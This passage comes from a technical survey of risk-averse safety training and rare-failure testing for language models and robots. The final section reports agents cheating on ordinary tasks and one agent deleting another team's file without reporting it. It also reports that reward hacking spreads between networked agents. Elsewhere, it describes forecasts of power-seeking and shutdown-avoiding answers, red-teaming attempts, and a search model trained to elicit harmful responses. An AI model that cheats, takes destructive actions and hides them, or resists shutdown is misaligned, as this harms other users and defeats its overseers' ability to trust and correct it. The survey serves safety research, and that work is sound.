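The last term is the weighted sum of all the increases in cost. It reportedly typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't require it to. The constraint also does almost nothing to improve quantiles that are already worse than the reference. Making one slightly better or worse leaves the total unchanged, so the gradient there is zero apart from a small effect of the smoothing used in training. A direct limit on CVaR would push hardest on the responses at those quantiles.

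RAD pools costs over all prompts. Training used only two responses per prompt, far too few to estimate a separate tail for each prompt.

Chittepu and colleagues compared several versions of RAD with Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, which they trained three times with each method. The table shows the share of responses to ordinary test prompts that the cost model classified as safe. The last column covers HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. For these prompts, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether each RAD response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful or more harmful.

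| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: less, equally, more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | not given |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | not applicable |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 40%, 29%, 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30%, 49%, 21% |

The CVaR version provides the clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters. It had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost (it reduced the mean by about 8% less), and it scored lower for helpfulness. This is the expected tradeoff for a tail constraint, so the constraint worked in this test despite RAD's loophole.

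On HarmBench, the CVaR version's small lead over Safe RLHF is well within the variation between training runs. The version with power weights, which emphasise the tail more smoothly, led more convincingly. But most of the improvement came from having any cost constraint, since Safe RLHF was less harmful than the model before safety training on 68% of prompts and more harmful on 12%.

### Preserving safety during later training

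Companies often adapt a finished model to a new task by training it further on examples, which can weaken its safety. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) try to prevent this with a chance constraint. They use supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, so the model learns to reproduce given texts and doesn't generate its own responses during training.

They start from a fixed set of prompts with safe responses. For each example i, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give the safe response:

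Δ_i = log π_ref(safe response) − log π(safe response)

The constraint allows at most a fraction α of examples to have Δ above a threshold τ. With the main settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the safe response can become more than about 10% less likely in at most 5% of examples.

Counting violations gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a sloping function that is never smaller:

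average of max(0, 1 + b(Δ_i − τ)) ≤ α

The constant b sets the slope and is 10 in their main tests. With τ = 0.1, the expression inside the maximum becomes 10Δ_i, so the condition simplifies to

average of max(0, Δ_i) ≤ 0.005

The constraint therefore limits the average deterioration, without letting improvements on other examples offset it. It is also stronger than a chance constraint, because it limits how severe the worst deteriorations are as well as how common they are. Setting the trial threshold to 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, which equals τ.

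At each training step, the method follows the gradient for the new task. If that would break the constraint or move the model towards the constraint's limit too quickly, the method adds the smallest correction that prevents it. The guarantee requires the constraint's exact value and gradient. In practice, the method estimates both from ten safety examples at a time, so violations remain possible.

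To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 safe responses, a step they call alignment. They then trained each model on 1,000 more examples, half of which were harmful. The table shows how many of 700 harmful prompts led to a response that a classifier flagged as harmful. These results are for models whose new task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

| Model | Original | After alignment | Ordinary further training | With the constraint |
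|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43% | 35% | 55% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43% | 55% | 67% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 79% | 91% | 78% |

As intended, the constraint kept each model about as safe as its aligned version. But the aligned versions were not very safe, and two of them were more harmful than the original models. A limit set relative to a reference model can't correct that model's failures. The constraint could also reduce performance on the new task. On school mathematics problems, the constrained Qwen 3.5 4B answered 27% correctly, compared with 63% after ordinary further training.

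Raising α from 0.01 to 0.2 had almost no effect on harm. The share of flagged responses stayed between 30% and 32%, and the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm score rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. All these settings are strict, since even α = 0.2 allows an average deterioration of just 0.02. The constraint also applies to the probability of fixed safe texts, which is only indirectly related to what the model writes for a new prompt. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest constraining the model's own responses in future work.

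### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary RLHF directly reduces the probability of a bad response only after the model has produced it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so training has fewer chances to suppress them further. RePULSe, the method of Zhao and colleagues quoted at the start of this section, trains a second model to find bad responses.

The second model tries to produce responses in proportion to

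π(y|x) · e^(−βr)

where r is the reward and β now sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. Suppose good responses have a reward of 5, and a bad one has a reward of −5 and a probability of one in 1,000. With β = 1, the bad response would make up 96% of the second model's output. Even if its probability were one in a million, it would make up about 2%. The factor π(y|x) keeps the search focused on failures that the main model might actually produce.

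The main model then trains on two kinds of sample. Training uses the model's own responses to raise the average reward in the usual way, and directly lowers the probability of the bad responses found by the search. Weights correct for differences between what the second model produces and what it should produce. The second model's training also favours finding many kinds of bad response over finding a single very bad one.

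Greenberg and colleagues' sampler also makes bad outcomes more common in training, but only by changing conditions the engineer controls. A language model's responses depend only on the prompt and the model's own random choices, so another model can learn to make the choices that lead to a bad result.

Zhao and colleagues first tried a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of failure exactly. The model had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a response was bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the probability of a bad response fell quickly and then levelled off. With RePULSe, it kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward was nearly the same as under ordinary reinforcement learning.

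They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, with responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. RePULSe generally gave a better combination of average reward and probability of bad responses, especially where that probability was low. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because the search used half the samples.

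They also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that adds ten tokens to a prompt and adjusts them to draw out a harmful answer. An attack counted as successful if even one of 1,000 responses was bad. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts.

RePULSe has no limit to satisfy, so the designer chooses the weight on bad responses and sees afterwards how rare they have become. The method may also work less well on better models, because the second model learns from failures and a well-trained model produces few of them. Zhao and colleagues also mention that the second model is trained to be harmful, so a powerful version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

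### When the cost model is wrong

A cost model makes mistakes, unlike a simulator's count of speeding steps, which is correct by definition. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in Safe RLHF's cost model.

A cost model trained on comparisons can rate a harmless response as unsafe, because when people choose the safer of two harmless responses, the model learns to give the other a higher cost. Safe RLHF also trains the cost model on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, but the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels as responses are added. Five responses to a prompt give five labels and ten comparisons, while 20 give 20 labels and 190 comparisons.

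The other weakness is sensitivity to keywords. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a user asks for help obtaining sensitive information from government databases. The response refuses and calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical", yet Safe RLHF's cost model classified it as unsafe. Training against that score would discourage a clear refusal. Pandit and colleagues add that cost models can miss harmful responses that avoid such words.

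Errors like these matter more when training concentrates on the tail. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the cost model gives high scores to all the harmful responses and 2% of the harmless ones. The cost model is right about 98% of the time, but only about one in 21 of its high-scoring responses is harmful. At α = 0.02, a CVaR method would train mostly on false alarms. If the cost model misses a harmful response, that response gets a low score and never enters the tail, whatever the choice of α.

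The penalty on KL divergence from the reference model limits how much the new model changes on average, but it doesn't prevent the new model from exploiting rare errors in the reward model. Suppose the reference model writes a certain text once in a billion responses, and the reward model scores that text 2 points too high. If the new model writes it once in 100 responses and nothing else changes, the text has become ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. With the penalty weight of 0.1 that Chittepu and colleagues used, the penalty subtracts 0.015 points of reward on average while the error adds 0.02, so the change increases the net reward.

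Tests that use the same cost model for training and evaluation can't reveal these errors. This problem affects the shares of safe responses that Chittepu and colleagues report, but not their HarmBench results, which came from a separate judge. Liu and colleagues also checked their results with a separate language model, which usually ranked their adjustable model above the original model and simple prompting. This suggests that the improvement wasn't only an artefact of the cost model, although such a judge can also make mistakes and may share some of them with the cost model.

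Pandit and colleagues train a cost model using only labels of safe and unsafe, and report that it agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the resulting language model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons. The better cost model could be useful to any of the methods above, but an error rate of 8% is large compared with a tail of 1%. Pandit and colleagues also replace the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess of average cost over the budget, and prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess small. The word "certifiable" in their title refers to this limit on average cost, and they say that it doesn't enforce safety for each response.

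### What carried over from control

Much of the mathematics carried over to language models, but the fixed limit on tail risk mostly did not. The CVaR formula, training on the worst episodes and gradually reducing α all work when an episode is a piece of text.

| Method | What it controls | Fixed limit | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF | lowest scores in a batch of prompts | none | 6 billion parameters |
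| α as an input | CVaR of reward for each prompt, averaged | none | 8 billion |
| RAD | improvement in costs over all prompts | relative to a reference model | 3 billion |
| Chance-constrained training | deterioration on fixed safe responses | relative to a reference model | 9 billion |
| RePULSe | probability of low-reward responses | none | 1 billion |

None of these methods requires the CVaR of a separate safety cost to stay within a preset budget, the usual tail constraint for robots. Such a budget would also be harder to interpret for a language model. An engineer can debate whether 25 speeding steps are too many, but a cost of −10 has no meaning outside the cost model that produced it. That model is trained on comparisons between responses, which determine only the differences between scores, and on safe and unsafe labels, which fix only the zero point. After retraining, the same budget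 could allow a different amount of harm.

The set of situations isn't fixed either. A simulator draws new layouts from a distribution that the engineer chose, but users write their own prompts, and some look for prompts that make the model fail. The pooled tail depends on the share of hostile prompts in the training data. For chatbot A, which always fails on hostile prompts, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 if they make up 1% of the data and 100 if they make up 10%. RePULSe searches for bad responses to prompts it already has, so it would need to be combined with a search for dangerous prompts. HarmBench and the ten attacks on RePULSe test how models respond to hostile prompts, but neither can represent attackers who keep adapting to a deployed model.

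Academic researchers ran all these tests on openly available models, so they don't show whether any leading laboratory uses the methods. In each test, an episode was one response to a prompt or the continuation of a short text. An agent that browses websites or edits files takes many steps, and their results depend on things outside the model. Harm can build up over an episode, as it does for a robot, and the agent may need to know how much of its budget it has already used. It could also do irreversible damage before it finishes, and a cost model that scores only the final text would be applied too late to prevent it.

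## How many trials does it take to check a tail constraint?

To check a finished policy, however it was trained, an engineer runs it many times and records the cost of each run. The number of runs matters because a tail limit concerns the rarest ones.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

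(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures a day.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim would take 4.7 million trials. A policy must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure, while one with a rate of one in ten million has a 74% chance.

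The textbook margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, is useless here because it is zero when a test has no failures. Because their larger language models had a close-to-zero probability of a bad response, Zhao and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which recalculates the result from many random resamples of the data. But resampling a test with no failures never produces a failure, so such a test still needs the 3/n rule.

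The same reasoning applies to a chance constraint if a "failure" is an episode that exceeds the budget. Confirming a limit of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 episodes without a failure, and confirming a limit of 1% takes 299. A test of 100 episodes can confirm the 10% limit at the same confidence only if at most four fail. Sixteen or more failures show that the policy breaks the limit, and five to 15 are inconclusive.

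### Ten episodes in the tail, or one

CVaR is harder to check because it also depends on how bad the failures are. A test of 100 episodes leaves ten in the tail at α = 0.1 and one at α = 0.01.

Suppose a running robot exceeds its speed limit at all 1,000 steps in 0.5% of episodes and never in the rest. Its CVaR is 50 at α = 0.1, twice the usual budget of 25, and 500 at α = 0.01. About 61% of 100-episode tests would contain no bad episode, so both estimates would be 0 and the robot would appear perfectly safe. In all the other tests, the estimate at α = 0.01 would be 1,000, so a 100-episode test can never give an estimate close to the true value of 500.

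An upper confidence bound has to account for disasters the test missed, so it requires an assumption about how bad they can be. The bound in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), for example, requires a known maximum cost. For the running robot, the maximum is 1,000.

One general bound starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) uses in its proofs. With 95% confidence, the recorded share of episodes below any given cost differs from the true share by at most

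ε = √(1.84/n)

To turn this into a bound on CVaR, we assume the worst case, in which a fraction ε of all episodes have the maximum cost and the recorded episodes with the highest costs fill the rest of the tail. With 100 episodes, ε is 0.136, which is larger than the whole tail at α = 0.1, so the bound equals the maximum cost regardless of the test results.

If every recorded cost is zero, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter bound. At most a fraction 3/n of episodes can have a nonzero cost, and no cost can exceed 1,000, so CVaR is at most 3,000/(αn). The table compares the two bounds for this case.

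| Clean episodes | α = 0.1: general bound | α = 0.1: 3/n rule | α = 0.01: general bound | α = 0.01: 3/n rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 429 | 30 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 136 | 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 43 | 0.3 | 429 | 3 |

Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC policies each had a CVaR of 0 over 100 test episodes on HalfCheetah. At 95% confidence, that shows only that each policy's true CVaR is below about 300, or 12 times the budget of 25. The true value is probably far lower, since the bound assumes that every unseen failure lasts for the whole episode. Ruling out a CVaR above 25 would have taken about 1,200 episodes without a failure.

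The general bound also loosens quickly as the tail shrinks. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proves an error bound proportional to 1/(α√n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so a tail one tenth the size needs about 100 times as many episodes. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) improves on this for bounded costs. Its bound has α inside the square root, which reduces the factor from 100 to ten. It also replaces the maximum cost inside the root with the CVaR itself, so it is most useful for policies with a small CVaR.

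### Miles, robots and responses

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

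That is the best case, because real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

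Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so injury rates are much easier to compare. Over a distance equal to Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, human drivers at these national rates would have about 200 reported injuries but only three deaths. Software changes also complicate the comparison, because miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike.

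Hardware papers on robots use far fewer trials. As and colleagues ran each policy five times on their racing car and ten times on the Go1, while Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per surface. Even if no trial had failed, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be 45%, 26% and 18%. (These come from the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for fewer than about 30 trials.) None of these tests could have confirmed a chance constraint at 10%. By contrast, He and colleagues ran 500 trials and recorded about 40 collisions, so the true collision rate is probably between 6% and 11%, clearly above the 1.7% they found in simulation.

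Running 3 million of Zeng and Dixit's 80-second trials would keep one robot walking for more than seven years. A simulator could run that many, but its error would then limit the accuracy of the check. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using samples from another, given a limit on how far the two differ. Suppose the share of episodes below any given cost can be up to one percentage point lower in reality than in simulation. Then 1% of real episodes could have the maximum cost of 1,000, and CVaR at α = 0.1 could be 100 even if millions of simulated episodes had no cost. Checking that the difference is that small takes trials on the physical robot.

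Language models are much cheaper to test, and generating 3 million responses is practical. But the tails used in training, mostly α = 0.1 or more, are far larger than the failure rates that matter. As with serious car crashes, a failure that occurs once in a million responses barely changes the CVaR of a tail that large.

A person or program also has to judge all those responses. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms in 3 million responses, alongside perhaps three real failures. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that people and language models can both be unreliable at spotting cheating agents. The benchmark's tasks instead contain planted loopholes, so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. This removes much of the doubt about the count, but only for the planted loopholes.

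### Making failures more common

Importance sampling, the technique behind Greenberg and colleagues' sampler, can also reduce the number of trials needed to test a policy. Suppose a policy fails once in a million trials, and a sampler makes it fail half the time while keeping the different failures in their usual proportions. Each failure then has a weight of two in a million, and 1,000 trials give the failure rate to within about 3%. Without the sampler, the same precision would take about a billion trials.

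This works only if the sampler covers every kind of failure. If it never produces a kind that makes up half of all failures, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the results won't show the error. It may be worse if the sampler produces that kind very rarely. If it did so once in 100,000 trials, 99% of 1,000-trial tests would miss it, and in the others a single failure would be weighted so heavily that the estimate would be about 50 times too high.

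For driving, if the speed-up that Feng and colleagues reported also applied to deaths, 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles, though only for crashes that other drivers cause. For language models, the second model in RePULSe could in principle serve as the sampler, but Zhao and colleagues use it for training and note that their way of rescaling the weights introduces bias.

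Deliberate search drops the weights and tries to make the policy fail. Finding a failure proves that it is possible but doesn't show how often it would ordinarily occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon.

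Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, shows how much finding failures depends on who is searching. In the company's public competition of November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts to break models, and 2.8% of them succeeded. Only about a quarter of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. The most resistant model failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts on that model would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

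### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that a chatbot refuses every time someone tries it may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It can be measured by sampling many responses or, for a specific response, calculated from the model's token probabilities.

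Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. A test of 1,000 prompts gives estimates up to about Q(1,000), and the aim is to forecast Q for much larger n. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between the score and log n, using only the ten prompts with the highest scores. The line comes from extreme value theory. It corresponds to a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0, fitted to the scores instead of to costs.

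For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. As n grew tenfold, the exponent of ten shrank from 6 to 4, or by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time:

| Prompts | Probability for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
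| 10,000 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A conventional test with one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

The forecasts also give the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

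### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with results from separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude models released in 2024. For most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword.

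The forecasts for the most dangerous prompt had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

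The fitted tail's errors were less one-sided than the bell curve's. It underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The difference was larger for estimates of the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold, where the fitted tail was wrong by a factor of six or seven on average and the bell curve by a factor of at least 2,000. This resembles Tangri and Calliess's finding that a Gaussian can enormously underestimate rare violations.

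A model can give the same instructions in many different words, so checking for one specific sentence misses other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 full responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. However, the test included only substances for which the highest probability among 100 prompts was below 0.5. Checking the forecasts also required at least a million responses.

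They also forecast whether system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular application, would lead it to choose answers that gave it power or kept it from being switched off. When no system prompt in the initial sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, their forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so the answers may not match what a model would do when it can act freely.

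Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. A fit to ten points also leaves a lot of room for error. If the top 0.1% in the example had a probability of one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million prompts would drop from 6.5% to 1.3%.

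The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate this by testing on past queries, but not if users change their prompts in response to what the model refuses. The method would be harder to apply to physical robots and cars, because nobody can calculate the chance that a given situation ends in a crash or repeat that situation exactly hundreds of times.

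### Agents that still fail often

Many AI agents still fail so often that a small test is enough to detect it. In early December 2026, Gray Swan published agents' average cheating rates on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

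Even the lowest of these rates is 8,000 times one in a million. At a rate of 8%, a test of 100 independent runs would almost certainly include a failure, and the worst 10% of runs (α = 0.1) would be mostly failures. The levels of α used in training are therefore fine enough for agents like these, but they become too coarse once failures are rare, which is also when testing requires many more runs.

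The measured rates are still imprecise. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. More repeats of the same scenarios would narrow the interval only up to a point, since 25 scenarios can't represent everything an agent might do.

Agents that work together also violate the 3/n rule's assumption that trials are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Tests of agents working alone would miss most of that risk. A test of a whole network in which no agent cheats is also weaker evidence if the agents influence each other. If the 256 agents were independent, the upper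 bound on the cheating rate would be 1.2%, but if they all copy the first one, the test amounts to a single trial and the upper bound is 95%.
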